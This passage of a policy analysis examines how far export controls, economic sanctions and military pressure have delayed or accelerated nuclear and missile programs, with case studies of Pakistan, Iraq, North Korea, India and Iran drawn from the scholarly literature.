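This is good evidence that controls cannot prevent a capable state from enriching uranium, but weaker evidence about whether they delay one. Union Carbide ran America's own enrichment plants, and its team started from Zippe's design and didn't have to hide its work. Many of the countries that succeeded alone were industrial ones, such as Sweden and Italy, which never built weapons. The programs that worried governments most got centrifuge technology from abroad. Wood, Glaser and Kemp (2008), in *The gas centrifuge and nuclear weapons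 proliferation*, describe it spreading from the Netherlands to Pakistan, and from there to Libya, Iran and North Korea. SIPRI's *Reforming Nuclear Export Controls* notes that diverted foreign supplies played a prominent role in the known cases of proliferation. Perhaps those states could have managed alone, but they presumably paid smugglers because they expected it to be quicker.

As Jenkins explains, Kemp accepts that export controls force a state to develop its own centrifuge and spend time fixing the problems that follow. Kemp also thinks they still limit access to high-performance centrifuges and to other ways of making bomb material, and he doesn't propose abolishing them.

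### A forecast of what secrecy was worth

In 1964, Union Carbide analysts estimated how long different kinds of countries would need to build a centrifuge plant for weapons. Their forecast, which the National Security Archive has published in part, is unusual because it gives separate times for countries with and without knowledge of American work.

| Type of country (examples from the 1960 study) | Without knowledge of US work | With it |
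|---|---|---|
| Industrial (West Germany, Sweden) | 8 years | 5 years |
| Intermediate (Israel, Brazil) | about 9 years | about 7 years |
| Non-industrial (Cuba, Egypt) | could not do it alone | about 9 years, with foreign advisers and imported equipment |

By this forecast, keeping American designs secret would delay an industrial country by three years and an intermediate one by two. A non-industrial country could not proceed without outside help.

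These numbers are rough. In 1960 the same company expected the three groups to need 5, 6.5 and 8 years. Over the next four years, its estimate for an industrial country without American knowledge rose by three years, as much as the delay it later attributed to secrecy. The information has also become much easier to get since then, so secrecy about a basic centrifuge would cause a much shorter delay today. But the forecast gives a sense of scale, and the countries with the weakest industry stood to lose the most time.

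### The case for buying time

*Export Controls and Nonproliferation Policy* (1994), a report by the US Congress's Office of Technology Assessment, concluded that controls were unlikely to stop a determined state in the long run but made weapons costlier and harder to produce, which could give other policies time to work. It concluded that controls might impose "significant obstacles and delays" in some circumstances and do little in others, depending on the weapon, the target's abilities, the quality of enforcement and above all the cooperation of other suppliers.

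The office didn't estimate the delay in years. It said the benefits were hard to measure and suggested that the government collect better data on effectiveness and publish licensing records for outsiders to study. Licensing records alone would not show the length of the delay, because a program that was refused a licence may have lost two years or bought the same part elsewhere a month later.

In *Frustration and Delay* (2019), the political scientist Lisa Langdon Koch also credits controls with slowing programs, and treats the delay as a secondary effect of policies meant to prevent proliferation outright. Koch's other work describes a weapons program as a series of decisions, in which leaders repeatedly choose whether to speed up or turn back as money and security conditions change. If that is right, delaying a program might matter because it gives leaders more time to change their minds.

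Kemp and the defenders of controls therefore disagree less than it seems. Kemp asks whether controls can keep a state from ever getting the technology, while the Office of Technology Assessment and Koch ask how much time and trouble it takes to get it. They still disagree about whether the delay is long enough to be useful, and the histories of particular programs are more informative on that question.

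### Britain and China lose their partners

Britain and China each lost an ally's help partway through their nuclear programs. British scientists had worked on the American bomb during the war, but in August 1946 the McMahon Act barred the United States from sharing nuclear secrets with any other country. Britain decided to build its own bomb in January 1947 and tested one in October 1952.

The act did little to slow British bomb design, because about two dozen British scientists had worked at Los Alamos, the American weapons laboratory. One of them, William Penney, went on to lead the British design team. Producing plutonium took longer. The first production reactor, at Windscale in north-west England, started up in October 1950, and Britain had only just enough plutonium for the 1952 test. American reactor designs and operating experience might have shortened that wait, perhaps by a year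 or so, but Britain would still have had to build the plants. If the United States would otherwise have given Britain plutonium or finished bombs, the act delayed a British weapon by nearly five years. The size of the delay therefore depends on what the supplier would have done without the controls, which is as hard to know as what the buyer would have done.

Cooperation resumed in 1958, after Britain had tested a hydrogen bomb of its own.

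The Soviet Union agreed in 1957 to help China build nuclear weapons, but it withheld a promised sample bomb in 1959 and withdrew its experts in the summer of 1960. China tested its first bomb in October 1964, only nine years after the project began and three years ahead of its original target (Hymans, in *The Threat of Nuclear Proliferation*).

The program might have beaten its target by more with Soviet help, so beating it doesn't rule out a delay. Two of China's plants give a better idea of how long the delay was. Soviet suppliers had delivered most of the equipment for the uranium enrichment plant at Lanzhou before they left, and Chinese engineers finished the plant and enriched the uranium for the first bomb there. The plutonium reactor was much further from completion in 1960 and didn't start up until 1966, partly because China chose to concentrate on uranium after the Soviets left.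 The withdrawal probably delayed the first bomb by a year or two at most, and China's plutonium by longer.

Hymans credits the early date to Nie Rongzhen, the general in charge, who protected the scientists from political interference. He argues that if Nie had been merely competent, the Cultural Revolution of 1966 would have caught the program unfinished and China would probably have had no bomb for another decade. If he is right, even a short delay would have been very valuable to an opponent. But China tested a hydrogen bomb in June 1967, a year into the Cultural Revolution, so its weapons scientists were better protected than his argument assumes, although they had made their main design breakthrough before it began.

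### Pakistan goes shopping

Pakistan began its weapons program in 1972 and pursued both plutonium and highly enriched uranium. In 1976 France agreed to sell it a reprocessing plant, which would have separated plutonium from spent reactor fuel, but withdrew in 1978 under American pressure. The withdrawal greatly slowed the plutonium route. Pakistan's first reactor designed to make plutonium for weapons, at Khushab, did not start until 1998.

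The metallurgist A. Q. Khan copied centrifuge designs from the Dutch plant of URENCO, a British, Dutch and West German enrichment consortium, and took them to Pakistan at the end of 1975. Pakistani agents then bought the parts in Europe and North America, often choosing items that no control list covered. In 1978, for instance, they obtained inverters, which supply electricity at the frequency that drives the centrifuges, from a British manufacturer. When Britain tightened its rules to stop further shipments, the agents ordered components in Canada from which Pakistan could assemble its own inverters, until, in 1980, Canadian police arrested some of the people involved. *A Resilience Framework for Understanding Illicit Nuclear Procurement Networks* argues that this is a general weakness of supply-side controls, because officials react to each new buying method after buyers have adopted it.

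Pakistan was making weapon-grade uranium at its Kahuta plant by the early to mid-1980s, roughly seven to nine years after Khan returned. Union Carbide had forecast that a non-industrial country with foreign knowledge and imported equipment would need about nine years. Pakistan therefore took no longer than forecast, even though the forecast assumed that no supplier would refuse to sell to it. Export controls could still have delayed the program by a year or two, because Khan's designs were newer than those Union Carbide had considered and might have allowed a faster program.

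The refusals delayed Pakistan's plutonium by up to two decades and its first bomb by much less, because the uranium route was faster. Better enforcement might have caused longer delays. The National Security Archive calls the American effort half-hearted because Cold War priorities came first, and after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in 1979 the United States needed Pakistan as an ally. Cleary's *Persuading Countries to Forgo Nuclear Fuel Making* finds American efforts in Iran, Brazil, South Korea and Pakistan during the 1970s similarly inconsistent. He also thinks a state's underlying circumstances usually influenced its decisions more than American diplomacy did.

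### Missile controls

President Ronald Reagan ordered the missile control policy in November 1982, but the regime took shape more than four years later and did not include most potential suppliers until the early to mid-1990s. Pollack (2011), in *Missile control*, judges it partly effective. In the late 1980s the Soviet Union, China and North Korea were the main exporters of ballistic missiles. By the early 1990s Russia and China had accepted the regime or similar limits, and Argentina had given up plans to become an exporter. North Korea accepted no limits, and states that could not buy better missiles turned to its missiles, which were developed from the old Soviet Scud. Iran's Shahab-3 and Pakistan's Ghauri descend from a North Korean design.

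Ellis argues in *Beyond Nonproliferation* (2001) that traditional controls barely affect suppliers like North Korea, though they may slow some programs or raise their cost. According to Pollack, North Korea's missile exports had fallen to very little by the early 2000s, before systematic efforts to intercept shipments began in 2003. He thinks American pressure on buyers such as Egypt, Pakistan and Yemen is the more likely cause. The same pressure failed with Iran and Syria, which moved from buying North Korean missiles to developing new ones with North Korea.

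India lost more time to missile controls than any of these states, but mostly on its satellite launchers. In 1991 a Russian company agreed to sell India's space agency cryogenic engines and the technology to make them. These engines burn liquid hydrogen and liquid oxygen, which lets a rocket lift heavier satellites. The United States treated the sale as a breach of the missile regime and imposed sanctions on both organisations in 1992. In 1993 Russia agreed to supply finished engines but not the technology. India started its own cryogenic project in 1994. Its engine failed on its first flight in 2010 and succeeded in January 2014.

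The ban delayed an Indian-made engine by at most those 20 years, because learning to make the Russian engine would have taken years anyway, and Indian police disrupted the work in 1994 by arresting scientists on spying charges that later collapsed. Russia supplied finished engines, which let India's new launcher fly from 2001, so the ban delayed the launcher much less than the engine.

The controls probably had almost no effect on India's missiles. The cryogenic engine burns liquid hydrogen, which boils at about minus 253°C, so crews have to load it shortly before launch. Armed forces avoid it for missiles that must be ready to fire, and India's long-range missiles use solid fuel. The Agni-V, with a range of more than 5,000 kilometres, first flew in April 2012, almost two years before the cryogenic engine worked.

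### Export controls or bad management?

*Botching the Bomb* (Hymans 2012) found that bomb programs had become slower, though they should have become faster if technology has become easier to get. All seven states that launched dedicated weapons projects before 1970 succeeded, in about seven years on average. Of the ten that had started since then, only three had succeeded, and they took about 17 years.

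Hymans thinks export controls can't explain most of the extra ten years, though he grants that the Non-Proliferation Treaty and its controls closed off the most straightforward paths to a bomb. The controls were weak until the early 1990s, when suppliers expanded their lists and began to enforce them seriously, but the slowdown had started about 20 years earlier. Suppliers also underestimated the problem. According to an event summary from the Wilson Center, an American research institute, most Western experts thought until the mid-1990s that centrifuges were too complex for developing countries, even though Union Carbide had warned otherwise in 1960.

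Hymans himself attributes the difference between early and later programs to management. Most early programs were in developed states where scientists had some control over their work, even in Stalin's Soviet Union. Most later ones were in developing states whose rulers gave orders about technical matters and rewarded loyalty over skill. Money doesn't explain the difference, since the states that failed were richer on average at the start than those that succeeded. In Iraq, Saddam's son-in-law Hussein Kamel gave the centrifuge team 45 days to get its first machine running. The team's leader had privately expected to need two years, and the costly rotor cracked on its first test.

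Libya is Hymans's best case because its suppliers were willing to sell. It ordered a complete enrichment plant from Khan's smuggling network and also received a bomb design. When the program ended in 2003, inspectors found much of the equipment still in its original packing crates. Controls may have contributed a little, since Western governments had intercepted a ship carrying centrifuge parts to Libya that October, but Libya was not using the parts it already had.

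The figures have weaknesses. One slow program, such as North Korea's, can shift an average of three successes by several years. The early group also includes the great powers, which had the best scientists and, before 1970, no treaty to evade. Some controls existed before the 1990s, as France's withdrawal from the Pakistani sale shows. Iraq is a less clear example than Hymans suggests. The group that Kamel backed made its steadiest progress once German experts were helping it, so access to foreign suppliers made a difference even under the same overbearing boss.

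A better test would compare programs that began before controls tightened in the 1990s with those that began afterward, but hardly any states have started programs since. The ten-year gap between the two averages can't be treated as the delay from controls, which probably caused less than half of it. The more plausible estimates for single cases are that controls delayed a first bomb by a few years or less.

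Export controls can also cause longer delays in badly run programs, which were already the least likely to finish. Kemp disagrees with Hymans about how hard the technology is, but accepts that a state must know how to run a research program, and that technology barriers can make internal weaknesses worse. He names Libya and possibly Iraq as examples. A well-run program can assign good engineers to replace a part that a supplier refuses to provide, as China did when the Soviets left. In a badly run program, the same refusal can halt work for years while officials blame each other.

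## Did economic sanctions slow weapons programs?

Economic sanctions put pressure on a whole country by cutting its trade, aid, loans or access to foreign banks, whereas export controls deny a weapons program particular goods. Sanctions can affect weapons programs in two ways that people often confuse. Sanctions in force can deprive a program of money and parts, and the threat of sanctions can persuade a government never to start one. Analysts can try to estimate in years how long the shortages delay a program, but deterrence is harder to measure that way because a program that never starts has no completion date to compare.

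### Programs that never started

Nearly a dozen states started nuclear weapons programs between 1960 and 1980, but only a couple did so over the next three decades, according to a Brown University profile of the political scientist Nicholas Miller. In *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (2014), Miller credits much of the decline to the United States. In the late 1970s Congress passed laws that required penalties for states pursuing the bomb, and Washington began to impose sanctions regularly, which made the threat believable. Governments that relied on American trade, aid or troops then had a great deal to lose, and leaders who weighed that risk in advance would usually decide not to start a program. The states that still went ahead were mostly isolated ones that American sanctions could hardly hurt.

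If Miller is right, sanctions will look much less effective than they are. Suppose 30 governments want a bomb and 20 depend on the United States. The threat of sanctions deters all 20. The other ten start programs, the United States sanctions them all, and one gives up. Someone who studies only imposed sanctions will count one success in ten, although the policy stopped 21 of the 30 governments. Social scientists call this a selection effect, because the threat determines which cases are left to observe.

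The real record of imposed sanctions is about as poor as in this example. Miller's *Stopping the Bomb* (2018) finds that sanctions ended an ongoing program in three of 22 cases, or about 14 percent. In a review of the book in Saunders, Coe and colleagues (2019), *Roundtable XI-9*, Matthew Fuhrmann compares judging sanctions only by the cases where they were imposed to judging a traffic law by the number of speeding tickets while ignoring the drivers who slowed down.

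Sanctions can still work after they are imposed if the target government misjudged them. South Korea and Taiwan, which both depended heavily on the United States, gave up their programs. They had started them before Congress acted, so they had not expected the penalties. A government may also expect only American sanctions and then face much costlier ones from many countries. Miller argues that this is why Iraq, and for a time Iran, backed down.

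Miller's doctoral thesis (2014) finds that from the late 1970s onward, countries that relied on the United States became less likely to seek a bomb, and it attributes most of the decline in new programs to this deterrent effect. He used a global sample of countries from 1950 to 2000, a new data set of American sanctions, and histories of the South Korean and Taiwanese programs. He measured dependence by trade, economic and military aid, and the presence of American troops. In his reply to the reviewers, Miller adds that no country firmly aligned with the United States has started a program since the late 1970s.

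Other changes in the same decade make the effect of sanctions hard to isolate. The Non-Proliferation Treaty took effect in 1970, and the main suppliers of nuclear technology began to coordinate their rules in 1975. Fuhrmann suspects that the treaty may have caused some of the change Miller attributes to American law after 1976. Miller answers that Libya, Pakistan, South Korea and South Africa all started programs between 1970 and 1976, so the treaty was not enough by itself. He adds that supplier rules applied to everyone, so they can't easily explain why American allies in particular stopped. His argument about the treaty is the weaker of the two, because the treaty probably gained force as more countries joined, which he partly concedes.

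American troops also make the effect of sanctions harder to isolate, because they give a state something to lose but also protect it, so it has less need for a bomb. Comparing the years before and after the late 1970s helps separate the two effects, since the United States was already protecting its allies when some of them started programs. The comparison doesn't show what the governments were thinking, and Julia Macdonald, another of the reviewers, points out that Miller mostly infers their beliefs from their behaviour. Taiwan, for example, may have believed the American threats and carried on anyway because it hoped to keep the work secret.

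None of this shows how many years sanctions delayed a program, and neither does the count of three in 22, which records only whether a program stopped. Sanctions that slowed a program by five years without ending it would count as a failure. The best evidence on the separate question of whether sanctions deprive programs of resources comes from Iraq.

### Iraq, 1991 to 2003

The UN Security Council banned almost all trade with Iraq in August 1990, days after Iraq invaded Kuwait. After the war, it required Iraq to give up its weapons programs before the ban could be lifted.

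The Iraq Survey Group (2004), in *Regime Strategic Intent*, concluded that Saddam Hussein ended the nuclear program in 1991 and found no sign of a concerted effort to restart it. Iraq's ability to rebuild the program declined over the following years, even though the regime stopped its nuclear scientists from leaving the country, found them related work and eventually raised their pay. The Washington Times (2004) reported that Charles Duelfer, who led the group, found that the time Iraq needed to build a weapon tended to increase while the sanctions lasted.

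Official forecasts of how long Iraq still needed allow a rough estimate of the delay. British officials thought Iraq might have had a crude device by late 1993 without the Gulf War, according to *Iraq WMD assessments, pre-July 2002*, part of the Iraq Inquiry, Britain's official investigation of the 2003 war. In 1993, the CIA forecast that Iraq would need five to seven years to make bomb material without sanctions or inspections, which meant 1998 at the earliest. In March 2002, the Iraq Inquiry records, British intelligence still thought Iraq would need at least five years once sanctions ended or stopped working, which meant 2007 or later.

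So Iraq got no closer to a bomb in about nine years, and each year of pressure delayed it by roughly a year. Measured from late 1993, the total delay by 2002 was at least 13 years, but that includes the effects of the war and of the inspectors who dismantled the plants. The forecasts rested on very little intelligence. British agencies also wrongly believed in 2002 that Iraq was pursuing a nuclear program, which made it look more advanced than it was, so the true delay was probably longer.

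How much of it came from sanctions is harder to determine. In December 2000 Britain's Joint Intelligence Committee (JIC), which assesses intelligence for ministers, considered four combinations of sanctions and inspections. The table gives the forecasts from its paper *Iraq's Military Capabilities* (2000).

| | With UN monitoring | Without UN monitoring |
|---|---|---|
| With trade sanctions | Much progress unlikely | A bomb in at least 5 years, probably longer, and only if sanctions were eroding and foreigners helped |
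| Without trade sanctions | Iraq deterred from making bomb material | A crude bomb in 5 years, probably longer, and a missile warhead about 2 years after that |

By these forecasts, either sanctions or inspections alone would have nearly stopped the program if they worked properly. Removing one would have made little difference while the other held, so the delay can't sensibly be divided between them. They also depended on each other. Iraq tolerated the inspectors, to the extent it did, because it wanted the sanctions lifted. During the 1990s, the UN commission responsible for Iraq's missiles and its chemical and biological weapons made 272 inspection visits to more than 1,000 sites, according to *Winning Without War* (Cortright, Lopez and Millar, 2002).

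From December 1998 to November 2002, Iraq was under sanctions but had no inspectors. It was also no longer short of money. Since late 1996 the UN's Oil-for-Food program had let it sell oil to buy civilian goods, and Saddam's government raised more than $11 billion outside UN control between the early 1990s and 2003, mostly through trade deals with other governments. Some of the money went into missiles. Despite the sanctions, Iraq imported at least 380 rocket engines from Poland and possibly Russia or Belarus, and by 2002 it had given its army a new missile, the Al Samud II, which the UN later banned.

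Yet Saddam did not restart the nuclear program. The Iraq Survey Group concluded that he wanted above all to get the sanctions lifted, and that discovery of a weapons program would have ruined his chances. If so, the sanctions held the program back in these years mainly because Saddam hoped to end them. Much of the evidence comes from interviews with prisoners who feared prosecution, but the group also searched and found no rebuilt program. Senior Iraqis assumed that Saddam would start again once the sanctions ended. By the end of 1999 Iraq was close to escaping them in practice, helped by foreign sympathy over its humanitarian crisis, so the delay might not have lasted much longer.

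Sanctions did less to hold back simpler weapons. The Iraq Survey Group judged that in 2003 Iraq could probably have made large quantities of mustard gas within three to six months, and could have restarted a basic biological weapons program within weeks or months.

### North Korea

North Korea had been under American sanctions for more than half a century when it tested its first nuclear bomb in October 2006. It tested five more by September 2017, as UN sanctions tightened. Fuhrmann lists the sanctions on North Korea since 2002 among the notable failures in Miller's count.

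The toughest sanctions came too late to prevent those tests. The Security Council first imposed sanctions on North Korea over its nuclear program days after the 2006 test, mostly on arms, weapons technology and luxury goods. The Council did not ban all North Korean coal exports until August 2017, a month after the country's first test of an intercontinental missile and a month before its most powerful nuclear test. After that, sanctions could delay only further advances, and North Korea still flew a larger intercontinental missile in 2022 and a solid-fuel one in 2023. North Korea had little trade with the United States to lose, and about nine-tenths of its trade was with China, which enforced the UN measures unevenly.

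The clearest slowdown in North Korea's program came from a 1994 agreement. That spring, North Korea unloaded about 8,000 spent fuel rods from its reactor at Yongbyon. The rods held enough plutonium for roughly five bombs. The United States sought UN sanctions and considered an air strike. In October, North Korea agreed to freeze its plutonium work in return for fuel oil, two power reactors and an easing of sanctions. In *The Eroding Value of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (2019), a commentary for the American think tank CNAS, Miller says the freeze held for eight years. North Korea extracted the plutonium from the rods in 2003, after the agreement had collapsed.

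The freeze therefore delayed those five bombs' worth of plutonium by eight or nine years. It may have delayed a first bomb by less, since the CIA thought North Korea already had enough plutonium for one or two bombs. Sanctions account for only part of that delay, because the negotiations also involved fuel, reactors and the risk of war. North Korea also started a secret uranium enrichment program during the freeze. Miller says it did so after the United States had repeatedly delayed the promised benefits, including sanctions relief.

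### Iran up to 2015

Iran faced American sanctions from the 1980s and UN sanctions from December 2006. In 2012, a European oil embargo and American penalties on foreign banks that handled Iran's oil money cut its oil exports by about half. Iran still went from a few hundred centrifuges at the end of 2006 to about 18,000 by late 2013, so any funding the program lost to sanctions was not enough to stop it growing quickly. Even in 2013, oil earned Iran tens of billions of dollars, far more than an enrichment plant costs. A shortage of carbon fibre did hold back its advanced centrifuges, but that shortage came from bans on particular goods and had little to do with the state of Iran's economy.

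Sanctions had more influence on Iran's willingness to negotiate. Under the 2015 agreement, Iran removed about two-thirds of its installed centrifuges and gave up nearly all its enriched uranium in return for sanctions relief. Macdonald argues from the decades before the deal that American sanctions alone do little to a state outside American influence, while Miller thinks Iran made the deal because international sanctions cost it more than it had expected. But the United States also conceded that Iran could keep some enrichment, and Miller acknowledges that inducements were important. Petrovics (2021), in *The Right Tool*, regards Iran and North Korea as highly resistant to outside pressure and warns that some policies may backfire.

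Saunders and colleagues consider whether Iran backed down but do not estimate the time gained. American officials estimated that the 2015 nuclear agreement lengthened Iran's breakout time, the time needed to produce enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb, from two or three months to about a year. If weaponisation would have taken a year anyway, as US intelligence thought, the agreement did not delay a first bomb. It still gave more warning, because inspectors could watch the enrichment plants but could not be sure of detecting weapons work in a hidden laboratory. If weaponisation would have taken only a few months, as some officials believed, the agreement also delayed a bomb by several months.

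Such a bargain works only if the target expects to get the promised relief. Miller argues in a 2019 commentary that the United States has repeatedly given governments reason to doubt this. Iraq stayed under crippling sanctions after dismantling its programs. Libya gave up its own in 2003, and eight years later American-backed air strikes helped overthrow its leader, Muammar Gaddafi. In 2018 the United States left the Iran agreement and restored sanctions although Iran was complying, and Iran later expanded its enrichment again. Anderson, Bell and Tretter also argue, in *The End of Inhibition?* (2023), that American policy against the spread of nuclear weapons is becoming less effective. Miller suggests involving Congress earlier in such deals, so that a later government is less likely to undo them, and using government export credits to make sure relief brings real trade.

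## When did targeted states speed up or hide their work?

In early 2018 Iran was enriching uranium to no more than 3.67 percent, and by April 2021 it was enriching to 60 percent. Between those dates, the United States left the nuclear agreement and restored sanctions, attackers killed the scientist who had led Iran's weapons work, and saboteurs cut the power at Natanz. This sequence, which critics of pressure often cite as evidence that pressure backfires, can't show whether pressure caused the increase, because a government that already meant to enrich further would have done so anyway. Acceleration is a faster or better-funded effort than the program would otherwise have made, so measuring it, like measuring a delay, requires guessing how the program would have gone if left undisturbed.

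### Telling acceleration from persistence

Timing is the easiest evidence to check. If a government had a plan before an attack, the attack can't have caused the plan, though it may have hurried its approval. Enrichment plants take years to build, so work on one that opens a few months after an attack almost certainly began before it. The timing fits better in Iraq than in most cases, since Saddam Hussein ordered a secret weapons program three months after Israel bombed Osirak.

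A jump in spending suggests that a government is serious, but outsiders rarely have good figures. According to the Modern War Institute's *Operation Opera Redux*, Saddam committed to a tenfold increase in scientists and money after the raid. That is well below the growth in Reiter's totals, which are doubtful. Costs also rise when any program moves from the laboratory to the factory, so even an accurate figure would overstate the raid's effect.

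Records of decisions are the best evidence of why leaders acted, though outsiders seldom see them while a program is running. Public explanations are much easier to find, but officials tailor them to an audience.

The last test is to compare the target with a similar state that nobody attacked or sanctioned. Good matches are rare, because governments don't choose their targets at random. Researchers can instead compare a state's behavior with its own behavior in years when it faced less pressure, or look for patterns across many states.

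### Does the response depend on how advanced the program is?

In a 2011 Belfer Center brief, Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer, a historian of Iraq's nuclear program, suggested that a state's response to an attack depends on how much of the work it has already mastered. A state with little nuclear infrastructure may give up, because rebuilding looks too expensive and suppliers may not want to sell to it again. A state partway to making its own bomb material could go either way, because the attack raises the cost of a bomb but also gives leaders a reason to want one, to deter the next attack. A state that has mastered the whole process may race to build a bomb, because it can rebuild quickly and the officials and scientists who have invested in the program will press for it. She named Iran as an example, since it could already make bomb material but its elite had not agreed to build a weapon.

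Syria fits the hypothesis because it made no known second attempt after 2007. Iraq fits less well. In 1981 it had no enrichment plant and no plant for separating plutonium, so it was closer to the early stage than the middle, yet it then started a much larger program. Iraq's money and experienced physicists probably mattered more than its stage.

Iran has now had the kind of attack Braut-Hegghammer wrote about, and the evidence so far is mixed. Nearly a year after the first strikes, US intelligence had not shortened its estimate of the time Iran needed for a bomb. In July 2026, though, US agencies reportedly thought the new supreme leader wanted a nuclear warhead. Braut-Hegghammer predicted that change of intention, but the change of leader could also explain it. Iran may want to race for a bomb but not dare to while Israel and the United States are watching.

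### Evidence from many countries

In *The Right Tool for the Job*, Petrovics combines 14 existing data sets to look for a pattern across countries from 1945 to 2012. The study measures a weapons-seeking state's effort by its enrichment and reprocessing plants. It counts a build-up in any year when the state added or enlarged a plant, and a roll-back in any year when it closed or shrank one. This captures temporary changes that a list of which states got the bomb would miss.

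Petrovics then records which of ten foreign policies each state faced in a given year, from sanctions and military threats to aid and defence agreements, and matches them with what the state did the following year, so that the policy comes before the response. A statistical model estimates the effect of each policy, controlling for the other policies, the historical period and the state's recent record.

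The table converts four of the results into odds. A figure of 1 means the policy made no difference, and "significant" means chance alone is unlikely to explain the result.

| Policy the state faced | Odds of a build-up the next year | Odds of a roll-back the next year |
|---|---|---|
| Military dispute | 1.9 times (significant) | 2.8 times (significant) |
| Explicit military threat | 2.2 times | 1.3 times |
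| Sanctions over its nuclear program | 1.1 times | 1.3 times |
| Civil nuclear cooperation agreement | 1.2 times | 1.8 times (significant) |

Petrovics concludes that some of the most prominent coercive policies are the most likely to speed up a program, and that lasting cooperation works best. The figures only weakly support the first claim. States in military disputes did build up more often, but the odds of a roll-back rose even more. Sanctions had no detectable effect in either direction. Explicit threats look the riskiest, but the data contain only 26 years in which a state faced one. States built up after six of those years, compared with about four expected at the rate for other years.

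When Petrovics compares each state only with itself over time, the effects of military disputes and nuclear cooperation become too small to distinguish from chance. Petrovics attributes this to the small number of observations per state and finds it implausible that foreign policy has no effect. But the effect of disputes would also shrink if disputes were more common among states whose programs were changing a lot anyway.

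The study also draws heavily on the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China, which account for 79 of the 167 years of build-up listed in its appendix. The main comparison contains about 140 build-ups, so at least 50 must come from those five countries. Data on American plants in the 1950s are little help in predicting how Iran will respond to a threat.

Petrovics writes that Iran revived its program in 2005, when talks broke down and the UN imposed sanctions. But the first UN sanctions came in December 2006, after Iran had resumed enriching, which was too late to have prompted the revival. Petrovics also counts Syria as a state that redoubled its efforts after an attack, which the known record doesn't support. The model covers only one year ahead, so it could miss the effects of sanctions that take several years to work, as Petrovics acknowledges.

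The study is reasonable evidence that military pressure makes weapons programs more likely to move either toward a bomb or away from one. It can't show how much sooner any state advanced.

### Iran from 2018 to 2021

Iran's escalation is the best-documented sequence, because inspectors were still measuring its enrichment and its politicians argued in public about what to do.

| Date | Pressure | Iran's next step | Sign that Iran had already planned it |
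|---|---|---|---|
| May 2018 | US leaves the agreement and restores sanctions | Exceeds the agreement's limits from July 2019 | None; it kept to the limits for over a year |
| November 2020 | Killing of Mohsen Fakhrizadeh | Law of December 2020; 20 percent enrichment from January 2021 | A bill with nearly the same terms, three weeks before the killing |
| April 2021 | Sabotage at Natanz | 60 percent enrichment within a week | The supreme leader had raised the idea in February |
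| June 2021 | Drone attack on a centrifuge factory at Karaj | Moves centrifuge production underground | Iran had announced an underground assembly plant in 2020 |

The evidence that outside pressure caused a state to speed up its work is strongest for the US withdrawal from the nuclear agreement with Iran. The agreement capped enrichment at 3.67 percent until 2031, and inspectors had repeatedly confirmed that Iran was complying. The U.S. Intelligence Community dates the first breaches to July 2019, 14 months after the withdrawal, and Iran then enriched to about 4.5 percent. Iran's shift from compliance to breaches after it lost the sanctions relief points clearly to the withdrawal as the cause. However, Iran had enriched to 20 percent before the agreement, so part of the later increase was a return to levels it had already reached.

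The killing of Fakhrizadeh on November 27, 2020 sped up an enrichment bill that was already before Iran's parliament. The bill became law within a week and required Iran to make at least 120 kilograms of 20 percent uranium a year and to install 1,000 advanced centrifuges. Nuclear Engineering International's *Iranian Parliament Approves Bill Specifying Increased Uranium Enrichment* (2020) had reported both requirements on November 5. After the killing, parliament raised the bill from "single-urgency" status, which meant considering it within two weeks, to "double-urgency", so that debate could start almost at once, according to Iran International's *Government, Parliament Dispute Way Forward Over Nuclear Program*.

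The final text, in NIAC's *Strategic Action Plan to Lift Sanctions and Protect Iranian Nation's Interests*, was tougher than the November bill on enrichment but looser on centrifuges. It required the atomic energy agency to start 20 percent enrichment immediately, where the bill had allowed two months. But it gave the agency a year to install 1,000 of its newer IR-6 centrifuges, while the bill had called for them to be running by March 2021. The killing therefore seems to have changed the speed of the vote far more than the content of the law.

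It is harder to say whether the bill would have become law without the killing. President Hassan Rouhani opposed it as harmful to diplomacy, and AFP's *Iran security body urges unity on nuclear policy* describes a public row between him and the speaker of parliament. Mehdi Khalaji, an analyst of Iranian politics, argued in the Washington Institute's *Iran's New Nuclear Law* that parliament had little say in nuclear policy and that the supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, was reluctant to take irreversible steps. If Khalaji was right about who decides, the parliamentary record is weak evidence of the real decision, which nobody has published. Khalaji also doubted that Khamenei was bent on carrying out the law, but Iran began enriching to 20 percent at Fordow the next month.

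Iran moved to 60 percent enrichment faster. On April 11, 2021, an attack on the electricity supply at Natanz damaged centrifuges. Iran announced two days later that it would enrich to 60 percent, and had begun by April 16. Rouhani called the decision "an answer to your evilness" (Associated Press 2021). His deputy foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, said Iran needed the material to make medical isotopes (Nuclear Engineering International, *Iran steps up nuclear activity following attack on its Natanz facility*). Khamenei had given a third reason in February, when he mentioned 60 percent uranium for nuclear propulsion (Iran Watch, *Iran to Increase Uranium Enrichment to 60% If Needed*, 2021).

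The annual U.S. threat assessment, published on April 9, said Iran would probably consider enriching uranium to 60 percent if it got no relief from sanctions, according to The Iran Primer's *U.S. Intelligence on Iran*, so the idea was clearly older than the sabotage. Still, a leader mentioning an option is weaker evidence of a plan than a bill with dates and quantities, and Iran might have kept the option in reserve for months if nobody had attacked Natanz. The sabotage probably determined the timing of the step and may have prompted the decision itself.

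### Retaliation, bargaining or politics?

Iran may have been bargaining rather than retaliating. Joe Biden, who won the US election in November 2020, wanted to revive the agreement, and each Iranian step gave him more reason to do so quickly. Volpe (2015) argues in *Proliferation Persuasion* that states often stop short of a bomb because the ability to build one is useful in negotiations. The threat works only if the other side believes the state will stop once it gets what it wants, which becomes harder to believe as the program advances.

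Much of what Iran did fits this. The law's title gave lifting sanctions as an aim, and in the IAEA's *Communication dated 29 January 2021 from the Permanent Mission* (2021) Iran called its steps reversible if the sanctions ended. It named the American exit as the root cause and the killing and sabotage as aggravating factors. Iran wrote the note to persuade other governments, so it is weak evidence by itself, but it is consistent with the timing.

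The technical details also suggest that Iran was enriching to 60 percent to send a message. SIPRI's *Why is Iran producing 60 per cent-enriched uranium?* (2021) argues that the material has no realistic use for Iran and can't make a useful bomb without further enrichment. Iran started at 9 grams an hour and almost immediately announced a cut to 5 grams, apparently so that the leftover uranium would match what it needed to make 20 percent fuel. At 5 grams an hour, collecting enough for one bomb would have taken about a year.

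If Iran was bargaining, it would have responded differently to the lifting of US sanctions than if it was retaliating. Washington and Tehran never restored the agreement, so this was not tested. Domestic politics probably mattered too. The conservatives who controlled parliament had opposed Rouhani's diplomacy well before Fakhrizadeh's death, though the killing may have strengthened their position.

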